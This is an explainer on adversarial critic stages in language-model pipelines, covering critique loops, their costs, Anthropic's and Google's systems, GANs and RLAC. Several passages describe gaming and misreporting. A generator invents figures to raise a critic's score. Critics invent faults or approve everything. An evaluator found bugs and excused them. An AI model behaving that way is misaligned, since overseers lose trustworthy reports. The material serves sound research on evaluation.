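# Adversarial Critics in Language-Model Pipelines: Separate Goals for Generator and Reviewer

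## What is a critic stage in a language-model pipeline?

A critic stage is a step in a language-model system that reads a draft and reports what is wrong with it or how to improve it. The stage that wrote the draft, called the generator, then revises it. Developers add critics to systems that write program code, answer questions, summarise documents and produce reports. Some developers give the critic a goal the generator does not share, so the critic succeeds by finding faults in the generator's work.

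### Pipelines, prompts and roles

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The prompt is the instruction a person writes for the model. The context includes the prompt and everything else available to the model when it produces its output. *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, lists instructions, tools, outside data and message history as parts of the context. A model that starts with an empty context has no record of earlier work unless the surrounding software copies that record in. Developers therefore decide what information each stage receives on each call.

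A pipeline joins several language-model calls. Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, describe the basic form as a chain, in which the output of each step feeds the next, and they list "generate, critique, revise" among its standard uses. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* calls a similar loop "evaluator-optimizer". Other writers use "author and reviewer" or "actor and judge" to mean much the same thing.

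One model can fill every role. It is the generator when the prompt asks for a two-page proposal, and the critic when a second call supplies the finished draft and asks for the proposal's weaknesses. Its weights, the numbers it learned in training, are the same in both calls, and only the context differs. Huang and Zhou also list two alternatives, which are to use a separate model as the critic or to get feedback from a tool such as a calculator or a test suite.

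### An example: a funding proposal

Suppose a small charity wants $200,000 from a foundation to test village wells for arsenic. A language model drafts the proposal from the charity's notes and the foundation's call for proposals. The draft states that 40,000 households in the district drink from untested wells and promises to end arsenic poisoning there within two years.

The software passes the draft to a critic, which flags that the budget covers testing but leaves nothing for the villages whose wells fail, and that no experienced reader will believe the two-year promise. The software also passes the draft to a fact-checker, a stage that checks only whether evidence supports each claim. The fact-checker compares the draft with the district survey and finds that the survey counted 40,000 people, not households. The generator then uses both reports to revise the draft. It adds money for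 new wells, corrects the figure and promises only to test every well within two years. A developer may run several rounds of this critique and revision.

This small case mixes together the questions of whether the proposal is good (the plan is sensible and the writing is clear), whether it is true, and whether it will win. Winning depends on things outside the document, namely the tastes of the foundation's reviewers and the quality of the rival applications. A draft's competitiveness is how well it would do against its rivals when judged by whoever chooses between them.

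The answers can differ. Correcting "households" to "people" makes the proposal more accurate but may make it less competitive, because the problem looks several times smaller. The promise to end poisoning in two years is bad planning, but a hurried reviewer might like it. A sound and accurate proposal can also lose because someone else sent a better one.

They also differ in how they can be checked. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) distinguishes factual checking, which compares a claim with a known answer, from computational checking, which covers problems such as puzzles and proofs, and aesthetic judgement, which is hard to measure objectively. A reviewer can check the number of people against the well survey, but has no comparable source for checking whether the opening paragraph is good. Whether the proposal wins has a definite answer, but it arrives months after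 the pipeline has finished, so any stage that works toward winning has to rely on a guess.

### Objectives, proxies and gates

A stage's objective is what it is told or trained to achieve, or what it is scored on. Developers can rarely score a stage on what matters, so they use a proxy, which is a measurable stand-in. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives the everyday examples of user ratings standing in for helpful conversation and passing automated tests standing in for working code. In the well proposal, a critic's mark out of ten for persuasiveness would stand in for the foundation's decision.

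Reward hacking means raising the proxy without improving, or while harming, what it stands for. One of Rogero's examples is a simulated robot claw that had to grab a ball. It hovered in front of the ball instead, which from the human observer's viewpoint looked like a grab. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, put the idea formally. For a task x and an output y, let R(x, y) be the value the developers really want and P(x, y) the score they can compute. The gap between them is

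Δ(x, y) = R(x, y) − P(x, y).

Reward hacking occurs when optimisation keeps moving toward outputs that the evaluator scores highly while their real quality falls. Early on, a high score often goes with real quality, but this stops once the search reaches outputs unlike those the evaluator learned from. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the maxim that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure.

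Suppose the critic of the well proposal tends to give higher marks to text with precise numbers. At first the generator gets those marks by quoting real figures from the survey. When it runs out of them, it can invent more, and the mark may rise from seven to nine while the proposal gets worse.

One protection is a gate, a check that a draft must pass before it goes on, whatever its other merits. Anthropic uses the word for a programmed check between two steps of a chain. With a score, good prose can make up for a doubtful figure. If the fact-checker acts as a gate, a proposal with a single unsupported claim is held back, even if the critic gave it nine out of ten.

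*Did the Problem Actually Get Harder?* (2026) describes a system whose generator rewrites computational problems to make them harder, and succeeds when a rewritten problem defeats a panel of other models. Because the generator could easily defeat the panel by corrupting the problem, a gate runs an executable validity check on each candidate, and only those that pass can count as successes. A separate council of models criticises rejected drafts, but it only gives advice and does not decide which candidates are admissible.

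### Adversarial critics

A critic can share the generator's goal of improving the draft. An adversarial critic instead aims to find or prove faults, so it succeeds where the generator has failed. For the well proposal, a developer might prompt a cooperative critic to suggest ways to strengthen the application, and an adversarial critic to give the strongest grounds on which a sceptical foundation officer could reject it.

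Such a goal can be set through training as well as wording. *MADA-RL* (2026) trains a critic that sees a question together with several generators' answers to it. One part of the critic's reward is its own correctness minus the generators' average accuracy, with the difference doubled. A right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so if a quarter of the generators are right, a correct critic receives 2 × (1 − 0.25) = 1.5. If all of them are right, a correct critic receives 0 and a mistaken one receives −2. The critic is therefore rewarded most for being right when most generators are wrong. Because it gives its own answer rather than a list of faults, it is similar to an adversarial critic but not a pure example of one.

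### Critique at run time and critique in training

A critique can change a draft or a model. In the well example, it changes the draft but not the generator's weights, so next month's proposal may well begin with the same faults. In training, developers use critiques, or the revisions that follow from them, to change the weights, which alters the model's later first drafts.

A poor critic's bad advice spoils only one document at run time, but in training the critic's habits can pass into the generator. Wang and colleagues point out that when AI judges supply the training signal, it reflects the judges' blind spots, and the trained model can learn to produce what the judges favor.

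Sources also differ slightly in their terms for gaming a score. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) associates "reward hacking" with what a model learns during training, and uses "specification gaming" for exploiting a badly stated task once the model is in use. Rogero uses "reward hacking" for both. The broader usage suits pipelines, because several rounds of revision can push a draft toward what the critic rates highly, even without any training.

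### Early history

Much of the theory goes back to *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018). They proposed a zero-sum game in which two models answer a question and take turns making short statements, and a human judge then picks a winner. In their example, the question is where to go on holiday. One debater says Alaska and the other says Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited service takes two weeks. They wrote the two-step version as ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), meaning that there is an answer x to the question q that the judge H accepts whatever objection y the opponent raises. The proposal added the idea that an opponent could help a judge who is weaker than either debater. It rests on the claim, which they called empirical, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

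In two 2022 papers, models wrote criticism as ordinary comments. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained models on human examples to point out errors in summaries, so that people checking the summaries would miss fewer errors. One summary placed a story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique noted that the setting was a video game. Because the critique task required an objection even to a perfect answer, they also trained the model to judge, yes or no, whether an answer has a flaw and whether a given critique is valid. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, used critique to produce training data. A model answered a harmful request, criticised its answer against a written principle, and rewrote it. After several such passes, each with a randomly drawn principle, the researchers trained the model on the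 final versions. In a second phase, an AI compared pairs of answers using similar principles, and its choices supplied the reward for further training.

Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, dropped the training. They used one model M with three prompts, and the first round for a task x looks like this:

- draft: y₀ = M(write, x)
- feedback: f₀ = M(criticise, x, y₀)
- revision: y₁ = M(revise, x, y₀, f₀)

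The loop repeats, keeping all earlier drafts and feedback in the context, until it meets a stopping condition. The paper's examples taught the model to name the exact phrase at fault and suggest a concrete way to change it. The paper gave later developers a method that requires only access to a model, and *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* (2026) still describes the same three roles.

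### Why use a separate critic, and why doubt it

The usual argument for a critic is that finding a fault can be easier than avoiding it. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) attributes this to search, since a generator has to find one acceptable output among a vast number of possible ones, while an evaluator has only the candidate in front of it. The writer of the well proposal must stay within the budget, fit the evidence, follow the foundation's rules and keep the reader's attention all at once, but a critic is useful if it notices even one missing budget line. Rejecting a draft is much easier than properly approving it, because one fault is enough to reject it, while approval requires ruling out every serious fault.

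Davidson and colleagues found direct evidence that models can learn to recognise a correct fact before they can produce it. They trained models from four open families, at two sizes each, on invented facts, such as the name of a cure for a made-up disease. At some points in training, the models verified statements well above chance while producing almost no correct answers. An Anthropic engineer who built an application-writing system gave a practical reason to separate the critic from the generator: models tend to praise their own work, and a separate evaluator is easier to make sceptical.

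But the critic is also a fallible model, and the same engineer found that it tended to be lenient toward model-written work. Huang and Zhou cite earlier findings that models cannot reliably correct themselves without outside feedback. The experiment with invented facts also showed a weakness in verification. After Davidson and colleagues retrained their models on a changed answer, the models gave the new answer to an open question but confirmed both the old and the new one when asked to verify. A fact-checker that relies on memory could likewise approve last decade's population figure. Raw accuracy can hide such a weakness, because if one claim in ten is false, a checker that approves everything is still right nine times out of ten.

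In some work, checking may now be harder than generating. The Qwen Team, which develops Alibaba's language models, argues in *The Verification Horizon* (2026) that coding agents now produce complex solutions easily and that checking them reliably has become the harder problem. Part of the reason is that people cannot state everything they want in advance, and often discover a requirement only when they see a result that violates it. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) describes a related problem in debate, called obfuscated arguments, in which the side defending a wrong answer builds a chain of reasoning so long and tangled that the honest side has no short rebuttal.

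Irving and colleagues had already noted that both an objection and the objection to it can be flawed. For example, the critic of the well proposal asked for money to build new wells. If the foundation's rules forbid spending on construction, a revision that follows this plausible advice will be worse than the first draft.

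## How is a generator-critic loop built?

A generator-critic loop usually has five steps:

1. The generator reads the task and writes a draft.
2. The critic reads the draft and returns a verdict, a list of faults, or both.
3. The software checks its stopping rules. If one applies, it goes to step 5.
4. The generator reads the critique and revises the draft. The software goes back to step 2.
5. The software returns one of the drafts.

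A developer still has to choose the critic, decide what a draft must do to pass, and set the stopping rules.

### Choosing and instructing the critic

The critic can be the same model as the generator. Anthropic sells a ready-made version of the loop called Outcomes. A developer describes the job and supplies a rubric, a list of criteria for judging the result. After each draft, the software starts a new critic with the same model and tools as the generator but without the generator's reasoning (Nowicki and Bhat, *Outcomes*, 2026).

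GitHub, a company that hosts software projects, lets its Copilot coding agent call a critic named Rubber Duck from another company's model family, because a model that reviews its own work has the same blind spots it had when writing. GitHub tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a GPT-5.4 critic on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of difficult problems from real software projects. The pair closed 74.7% of the gap between Sonnet alone and Claude Opus 4.6, a stronger model, but the gain was modest. On problems that involved at least three files and would normally take 70 or more steps, the pair scored 3.8% above Sonnet alone. GitHub did not report how Sonnet would have done with a second Sonnet as its critic, so the test cannot show how much of the gain came from mixing families. In May, GitHub (2026) added the reverse pairing, in which a Claude critic reviews a GPT model's work.

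The critic can return a score, written comments or both. Software can compare a score with a pass mark, but a score of six out of ten for a proposal to build village wells gives the generator little to act on. A comment that the budget has no money for villages whose wells fail gives it a specific problem to fix. Scores and comments both depend on the criteria. Anthropic's *Define outcomes* recommends criteria such as "the file has a price column with numbers in it" over "the data looks good", because vague criteria produce noisy grades.

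Nowicki and Bhat give an example in which a model wrote a one-page brief on the economics of fast-charging stations for electric cars. The task included reporting the finances of a named operator. The stricter rubric required the company's net profit or loss, cited to its annual or quarterly filing with the US securities regulator. The grader sent back the first draft, which cited a news article, and the second, which cited a press release that the company had filed with the regulator. It accepted the third draft about 13 minutes after the start. A grader with only the original task would have had no reason to reject either source.

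The pass mark can apply to the average score or to each criterion separately, so that a draft must pass every one. Nowicki and Bhat warn that graders usually fail by approving everything, and they prefer to err toward strictness. If the grader is too strict, the loop runs an extra round, which is better than ending with a faulty draft because the grader was too lenient. This assumes that the generator can fix the problems the grader identifies. They note that if it can't, the developer pays for every permitted round and the draft still fails.

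Most designs let only the generator change the draft. *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours (Without Losing the Plot)* (Prabaker and Wilson, 2026) recommends that the critic identify the defect and leave the generator to find the cause and repair it. A critic that rewrote the draft itself would add changes that no other stage had checked.

### When to stop and which draft to keep

The simplest stopping rule is a fixed number of rounds. It takes no account of what the drafts contain, so it wastes work on easy tasks and may cut off hard ones. Shrivastava (2026), in *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops*, combined it with three other rules. After each revision, the software stops if any of these is true, checking them in order:

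- the critic has approved the work;
- the last two revisions hardly changed the draft's meaning;
- a quality score has stopped rising;
- the loop has reached its maximum number of rounds.

To measure a change in meaning, the software converts draft t into an embedding eₜ, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. It then computes

dₜ = 1 − cos(eₜ, eₜ₋₁),

which is near 0 when two successive drafts mean almost the same thing. The loop stops after two values in a row below 0.06. One question asked whether cypress and ajuga are both genera. Over four rounds the answer grew from 16 words to 162, while the distances between drafts were 0.144, 0.027 and 0.007. The software therefore stopped at the fourth round instead of the sixth.

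The limit on rounds is the only rule certain to end the loop, so it can have no exceptions. When Shrivastava allowed only the critic's approval to end the loop early, the runs used all six rounds.

Developers usually set a low limit on the number of rounds. Huang and Zhou report that generator-critic systems in commercial use settle within one or two critiques, and Anthropic's Outcomes allows three rounds by default and 20 at most. Huang and Zhou put loops that end on an outside check, such as a test suite, in a separate design category because these can sensibly continue until the check passes. Developers can also set a minimum. In one version of Self-Refine in *ATLAS* (2026), the critic could not accept a draft until the generator had revised at least twice.

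How many rounds help depends on the task. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026), models that repeatedly revised their own answers gained almost nothing after the first pass. But *Framing Goal-Directed Reasoning with Critique-Centric Refinement for LLM-Symbolic Planning* (2026) describes a planning system whose success rate rose from 81.67% to 85.21%, 88.33% and then 90.83% over three rounds. A plan can contain several linked errors, and one revision may not fix them all.

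Most loops return the last draft, but revision can make a draft worse. *CriticGen* (2026) compared answers before and after revision. Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small model, made 27.42% of them worse, while a model trained specifically to evaluate and revise answers made 6.72% worse. Returning the best draft would avoid this if the software could identify it.

Shrivastava estimated the benefit of that ability on 60 test questions, using a quality score from 0 to 1. In a six-round loop, the first draft averaged 0.700, the last draft averaged 0.670, and the highest-scoring draft from each run averaged 0.785. The 0.785 figure probably overstates the benefit, because the scores came from a small, noisy AI judge and the highest of six noisy scores is often inflated by luck. The version that consulted the judge each round used 129% more tokens than the plain six-round loop, even though it stopped after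 2.4 rounds on average. The questions had short answers that the model could often get right the first time, so longer documents might gain more from revision.

### How the cost grows with each round

Developers pay for the tokens a model reads as well as those it writes. In Self-Refine, each revision call rereads all the earlier drafts and feedback. Suppose the critic rereads them too. Let T be the length of the task materials, D the length of a draft and F the length of a critique, all in tokens. In round i, the critic reads T + iD + (i − 1)F, and the generator then reads T + iD + iF. With the first draft included, the total input over k rounds is

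T + 2kT + k(k + 1)D + k²F,

and the total output is (k + 1)D + kF. Output therefore grows in step with the number of rounds, but the input from old drafts and critiques grows roughly with its square.

The table gives the combined input and output tokens for the well proposal, assuming the notes and the foundation's rules take 3,000 tokens, each draft 1,000 and each critique 500.

| Rounds of critique | Both stages reread the whole history | Both stages read only the task, latest draft and latest critique |
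|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| 1 | 14,000 | 14,000 |
| 3 | 43,000 | 34,000 |
| 6 | 109,000 | 64,000 |
| 10 | 239,000 | 104,000 |

In the last column, the critic receives the task and the current draft, and the generator receives both of these plus the new critique, so every round adds the same 10,000 tokens. This saves tokens, but a generator that doesn't receive earlier critiques may bring back a fault it has already fixed.

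Shrivastava's writer received the latest feedback but not the full history, and its token use rose only a little faster than the number of rounds. On the questions used for tuning, one round took 1,548 tokens on average, three took 5,217 and six took 11,281.

Many providers offer prompt caching, a discount on text that a model has recently processed. Caching reduces the bill for rereading but not the number of tokens the model processes (*FlowPlan*, 2026). Even with the discount, input can account for most of the spending, as in coding sessions recorded by the University of Washington's *SyFI TraceLab*, where output made up only 11%.

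Review can also use more tokens than the original work. *Tokenomics* (2026) measured token use on 30 software tasks in ChatDev, a system in which models play the members of a software team. On average, the stage in which a programmer and a reviewer discuss and change the code accounted for 59.4% of all tokens. This includes the programmer's revisions as well as the reviewer's reading.

### Anthropic's application builder

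A system from Anthropic combines many of these choices. In *Harness design for long-running application development*, Rajasekaran (2026) describes how it grew from an experiment in website design into a system that builds complete applications. Generative adversarial networks, in which two models train against each other, inspired its split into a generator and an evaluator, although neither model's weights change in this system.

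In the website version, the evaluator graded each page on design quality, originality, craft and functionality. Rajasekaran gave these criteria to both the generator and the evaluator, with more weight on design quality and originality because Claude already did well on the other two. Graded examples showed the evaluator how to apply the criteria. The evaluator opened the live page in a browser, moved around it and took screenshots before writing its critique. The generator then either refined the design or started again with a different one.

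Each run took 5 to 15 rounds and up to four hours. Scores generally rose and then levelled off. In one run, the generator spent nine rounds on a conventional dark website for a Dutch art museum, then in the tenth replaced it with a three-dimensional gallery that visitors could walk through. Later versions tended to be better, but Rajasekaran regularly preferred one from the middle of a run to the last. This may be partly because the designs became more complicated as the generator responded to criticism.

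Even the first drafts, written before any criticism, were noticeably better than pages from a model without the criteria, so some of the improvement came from telling the generator what good work looked like. Comparing the full loop with a bare prompt would wrongly credit that part to the critic. A phrase in the criteria about the best designs being "museum quality" also had the side effect of making the pages look more alike.

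For complete applications, Rajasekaran added a planner that expanded a request of one to four sentences into a full product specification. The planner avoided detailed technical decisions, because an early mistake would spread into everything built on it. The generator then worked in sprints, adding one feature at a time.

Before each sprint, the generator proposed what it would build and how to test it. The evaluator reviewed the proposal, and the two exchanged files until they agreed on a "sprint contract" that defined when the work was done. The contract for one sprint on a tool for designing game levels had 27 criteria. Because they agreed on the criteria beforehand, the generator could not declare an easier version of the feature finished, and the evaluator had specific criteria to test.

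After the generator wrote the code, the evaluator operated the running program as a user would and checked its database. It graded the sprint on product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality. If the sprint scored below the threshold on any criterion, it failed, and the generator received a detailed account of the problem. For example, one contract required that dragging the mouse fill a rectangle with tiles. The evaluator found that the program placed tiles only where the drag began and ended, and it named the function that was not running properly.

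### Tuning an evaluator that excused faults

In early runs, the evaluator found real faults but dismissed them as minor and approved the work anyway. It also tested features superficially and missed less obvious bugs. Rajasekaran read its logs, looked for decisions that a human reviewer would have made differently, and rewrote the prompt to correct them. After several rounds, the evaluator's grading was reasonable, although it still missed some bugs in rarely used parts of the programs.

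The logs were important because an approval alone doesn't show whether the evaluator missed a fault or found it and excused it. Missed faults call for more thorough testing, while excused ones call for a firmer rule about what the evaluator may overlook. Prabaker and Wilson, describing the same work, add that early evaluators put off bugs they had found instead of requiring a fix. They recommend reading the whole log, since a model's summary of a run can leave out the observation that made a bad decision seem reasonable.

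This tuning fitted the evaluator to the standards of one engineer, who then judged the finished applications. The resulting system may suit that engineer better than other users.

### What the system cost and produced

The main comparison began with a one-sentence request for a program to make retro video games. A single agent finished in 20 minutes and cost $9. The full system, using the same Claude Opus 4.5 model, took six hours and cost $200. In the single agent's program, game characters appeared but did not respond to the controls. The full system's program let Rajasekaran move a character and play, though a high wall blocked the way through one level.

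These are one engineer's comparisons, not a controlled trial. Rajasekaran reported a single run of each system on this request and judged the results knowing which system had produced each. Besides the evaluator, the larger system had a planner, which turned one sentence into 16 features over ten sprints, and far more time and money. The comparison therefore cannot show how much the evaluator contributed, or what the single agent could have done with $200. Prabaker presented the full system as an expensive experiment, not a sensible default.

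Anthropic then released Claude Opus 4.6, and Rajasekaran began removing parts of the system one at a time. The new model could work for more than two hours without sprints, so the evaluator now tested the program after a complete build. A request for a music production program took 3 hours 50 minutes and cost $124.70:

| Phase | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | 4.7 min | $0.46 |
| First build | 2 h 7 min | $71.08 |
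| First evaluation | 8.8 min | $3.24 |
| Second build | 1 h 2 min | $36.89 |
| Second evaluation | 6.8 min | $3.09 |
| Third build | 10.9 min | $5.88 |
| Third evaluation | 9.6 min | $4.06 |

The three evaluations together cost $10.39, about 8% of the total. The two builds that followed criticism cost another $42.77, so most of the expense of having a critic came from acting on what it found. In the first evaluation, the evaluator reported that users could not drag sound clips along the timeline, and in the second, that the record button did not capture sound. Claude could not hear, so the evaluator could test the controls but not judge the music. Prabaker and Wilson listened to the music and thought it was poor.

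### Why a stronger model needed the evaluator less

An evaluator can improve only the work that the generator would otherwise get wrong. With Opus 4.5, Rajasekaran's applications were close to the limit of what the generator could build reliably, and the evaluator caught significant faults throughout. Opus 4.6 could handle many of the same tasks alone, so on those the evaluator added time and cost for little benefit, but it still helped with the parts that were difficult for the new model. A developer therefore has to reconsider whether the evaluator is worth using whenever the model or the task changes.

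Anthropic still recommends separate checking for stronger models. A newsletter on AI agents by kenhuangus quotes its advice for the later Claude Fable 5 that separate verifiers with a fresh context "tend to outperform self-critique". Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) reports that agents using Outcomes completed up to 10 points more tasks than agents in an ordinary prompting loop, with the largest gains on the hardest problems. This fits Rajasekaran's explanation, but 10 points is the best result, not the average, and the figure comes from Anthropic, which sells the product.

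### Google's Jules critic

Jules, Google's coding agent, has a critic that reviews each proposed code change before the user sees it. *Meet Jules' sharpest critic and most valuable ally* (Korevec, Hassen and Zhang, 2025) describes the first version. Jules writes a patch, a set of changes to existing code. The critic reads the patch and its description and flags problems, such as a change that silently drops a required field. The critic leaves the repairs to Jules and can review each new patch until it finds no more problems.

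The main difference between the first Jules critic and Anthropic's evaluator was that the critic judged the finished patch in a single reading, without tools, while the evaluator ran the program and tried to use it. Reading takes less compute and can reveal inefficient code even when the program works well for the user, but running the program can show that a feature does nothing when clicked. Korevec and colleagues planned to give later versions of the critic tools such as a code interpreter, and they still told users to review the code themselves.

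Google later let users see the critic's assessment as it worked and gave the critic more background information, according to *Improved Jules Critic* (2025). In January 2026, it added another critic that reviews Jules's plan before coding begins when no person has to approve the plan. An error at that stage is easy to correct because no code depends on it yet. *Introducing the Planning Critic for Auto-Approved Plans* (2026) reports a 9.5% reduction in task failure rates. Google did not give the original rate, but if the reduction is relative, a 20% failure rate would fall to about 18%.

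## What changes when the critic has a different goal from the generator?

When one model repeatedly revises its own text under a fixed instruction, it soon makes almost no further changes. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, gave GPT-5.5 the abstracts of 50 machine-learning papers and asked it ten times in a row to improve each one without changing its technical content. With randomness in the model's word choice turned off, the first revision changed about 6% of the text on average and the tenth changed 0.03%. A Gemini model compared versions of ten of the abstracts and preferred the last version every time, so the revisions seem to have improved the writing.

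That experiment had no separate critic, but a critic that applies the generator's own criteria would probably run out of objections similarly. *The Mirror Loop* (2025) compares self-critique with and without outside evidence in models from three companies, and argues that without such evidence a model mostly rewords its answer, which sounds more confident but barely changes in content. A different goal can keep the critic searching longer, but it also gives the critic a reason to object when nothing is wrong.

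### Four goals for a critic

Each goal in the table rewards something useful, and each also has a cheap answer that fits the instruction without helping the draft.

| The critic's goal | What the goal rewards | The cheapest way to meet it badly |
|---|---|---|
| Apply the generator's own criteria | Noticing where the draft falls short of the agreed standard | Approve everything |
| Find faults | A thorough search, including for small defects | Fill the list with trivial or invented faults |
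| Refute the work | One objection strong enough to sink the draft | Object to every draft, right or wrong |
| Make the work beat its rivals | Attention to what the reader will compare and prefer | Demand bolder claims |

The generator in the village-well example wrote its proposal to meet the foundation's criteria, so the draft has a paragraph for each of them. A critic with the same criteria can confirm that the draft covers each one and approve it. It may never check whether the district has a laboratory that can test the water, because the criteria don't mention laboratories.

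A critic told to find faults is more likely to question a draft, but it is told to find them whether or not there are any. *Toward Epistemic Stability* (2026) describes a method in which a model writes a draft, names exactly three flaws in it and then revises. The fixed number prevents an empty critique. But if the draft has five real flaws, the critic leaves out two, and if it has only one, the critic has to come up with two more and the generator then changes two passages that were fine.

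A critic that aims to refute the proposal needs only one decisive objection, such as that the survey counted people instead of households, and has little reason to mention a clumsy paragraph. *RedDebate* (2025), a system in which models debate to make their answers safer, includes a prompt for a "devil" agent that must always disagree with the agents it targets, "regardless of their correctness". The agent may raise minor or speculative flaws. Its verdict carries no information because it is the same for right and wrong answers. Only its specific objections can be useful, and another stage has to judge them.

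A competitive critic might point out that other applicants will also offer to test wells, so the proposal should explain what this charity does better. It might also ask the generator to restore the promise to end arsenic poisoning in two years. That promise makes the application look stronger, and the critic is not penalized if it is unrealistic. A fact-checker can catch a false population figure, but it has less evidence to check a promise against.

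A prompted critic can give these easy answers because nothing penalises it for a bad objection or a careless approval. Training can add a penalty, provided something outside the critic can detect its mistakes.

### The comparison with generative adversarial networks

The best-known example of training two models with opposed goals is the generative adversarial network (GAN). In *Generative Adversarial Nets*, Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) trained a generator to turn random numbers into images, such as handwritten digits. A second network, the discriminator, received real and generated images and estimated the probability that each was real. The paper compares the two networks to counterfeiters and police, who each improve by competing with the other.

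In symbols, the game is

min_G max_D E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))].

Here x is a real image, z is the random input, G(z) is the generated image, D is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that an image is real, and E means the average. The discriminator raises the total by giving high estimates to real images and low ones to generated images. The generator lowers it by producing images that the discriminator rates as likely to be real. Training alternates between small updates to each network.

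For any fixed generator, the best possible discriminator gives an image the value

D*(x) = p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_g(x)),

where p_data and p_g are how often the image occurs among real and generated images. An image three times as common among the real ones would get 3/4. If the generator matches the real images perfectly, the value is 1/2 everywhere and the discriminator can only guess. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that training reaches this point if the networks have unlimited capacity and the discriminator becomes optimal at each step. Real networks do not meet these conditions.

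Without them, players with opposed goals can keep reacting to each other indefinitely. *Improved Techniques for Training GANs* (2016) gives an example in which one player adjusts x to lower the product xy, and the other adjusts y to raise it. The balance point is x = y = 0. If they start at x = 1 and y = 0, the second player raises y because x is positive, and the first then lowers x because y is positive. Once x falls below zero, the second player starts lowering y. With very small steps, x and y circle the balance point without reaching it. *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* (2018) found the same circling in a very simple GAN.

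Comparing a GAN to a prompted loop, such as Rajasekaran's application builder, is useful but has limits. In both, the generator improves by responding to an opponent, and the opponent has to improve too. Goodfellow and colleagues warned that a generator trained too long against an unchanging discriminator may start producing nearly the same output from many different inputs.

But a prompted critic's weights stay fixed, so it cannot keep up as the generator improves. A discriminator also learns from examples known to be real or generated, while the critic of the well proposal usually has no set of funded and rejected proposals to learn from. And differentiating a discriminator's output shows how to adjust each of the generator's weights, whereas a prompted critic returns comments, which the generator may misunderstand or follow too far.

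Even the limited guarantee for GANs therefore does not apply to a prompted loop. The critic may call a two-year timetable unrealistic and then, after the generator extends it to four years, call it too slow. Huang and Zhou recommend a quality threshold or a limit on rounds partly because a loop can oscillate like this.

### RLAC: a critic that chooses the test

*RLAC* (Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Critic, 2025), which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, comes closer to a GAN because it trains the critic along with the generator. Checking a long answer takes a lot of work because every factual claim in a biography could be wrong, and a program could fail on any of countless inputs. To reduce this work, the critic picks one thing that is likely to be wrong, and an outside validator checks only that.

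Let s be the instruction, a the generator's output and c a test. R(s, a, c) is 1 if the output passes the test and 0 if it fails. An output is fully correct only if it passes every test, so its true value is the minimum of R(s, a, c) over all possible tests, because one failure makes the minimum 0. No one can run every possible test on a program, so RLAC lets the critic look for one that fails:

max_G min_C E[R(s, a, c)].

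The generator produces an output from an input, and the critic reads both before choosing a test. The output scores 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails, so the average score is the chance of passing. The generator tries to maximise that chance, and the critic tries to minimise it. This is equivalent to running every possible test only if the critic always finds a failing test when one exists. A real critic misses some, so the generator still gets credit for some faulty outputs.

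A round of training has five steps:

1. The generator writes several outputs for each instruction, ten for a biography or eight for a programming problem.
2. The critic reads each output and proposes tests, four for a biography or two for a program.
3. The validator runs the tests.
4. Training makes the generator more likely to write outputs that passed and less likely to write those that failed.
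5. Training makes the critic more likely to propose tests that exposed a real failure and less likely to propose the others.

Both updates use direct preference optimisation, a method that adjusts a model using pairs of better and worse outputs.

### Why the critic still needs a validator

Suppose a biography contains 20 claims and one is false. Checking one claim at random finds the error 5% of the time. If a critic picks the false claim 60% of the time, a validator choosing at random would have to check 12 of the 20 claims to match one check chosen by the critic. The critic also gives the generator a clearer signal, because the faulty biography passes 95% of random checks but only 40% of the critic's, while a biography with no errors always passes.

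Suppose there are 100 biographies, half with one false claim and half with none. The critic has to name one claim in each as false. It finds the false claim in 30 of the 50 faulty biographies and is wrong in the other 70 cases. If training accepted every accusation, all 100 biographies would score 0, and the generator would learn nothing about the difference between true and false claims. The critic would get the maximum score whichever claims it named. A validator that checks the 100 named claims confirms 30 accusations and dismisses 70.

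*RLAC* tested this by replacing the validator's verdicts with random ones. The generator's FactScore, the share of its claims that Wikipedia supports, ended at 0.607, slightly below the 0.619 it had before training.

The validator also has to confirm that the accusation concerns something in the draft. For biographies, the critic names a sentence and a false claim it supposedly contains. The validator first checks that the sentence makes that claim, because otherwise the critic could win by inventing a falsehood and attributing it to the generator. It then checks the claim against Wikipedia.

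For code, the critic supplies an input but no expected output. The validator runs the generator's program and a reference program on that input and counts any difference in their outputs as a failure. Another model wrote the reference programs, and the researchers kept those that did very well on existing tests. A few may still be wrong, in which case the validator would mark a correct program as a failure.

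### What RLAC achieved

The biography experiment used 120 people for training and 50 for testing. The table shows the average number of correct and incorrect facts in an eight-sentence biography by Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba.

| Training method | Correct facts | Incorrect facts | FactScore | Checks during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.51 | 11.97 | 0.653 | – |
| ArmoRM, a fixed scoring model | 23.31 | 8.92 | 0.723 | – |
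| FactTune-FS, which checks every claim | 25.10 | 3.84 | 0.867 | 438,949 |
| RLAC | 24.33 | 3.03 | 0.889 | 76,800 |

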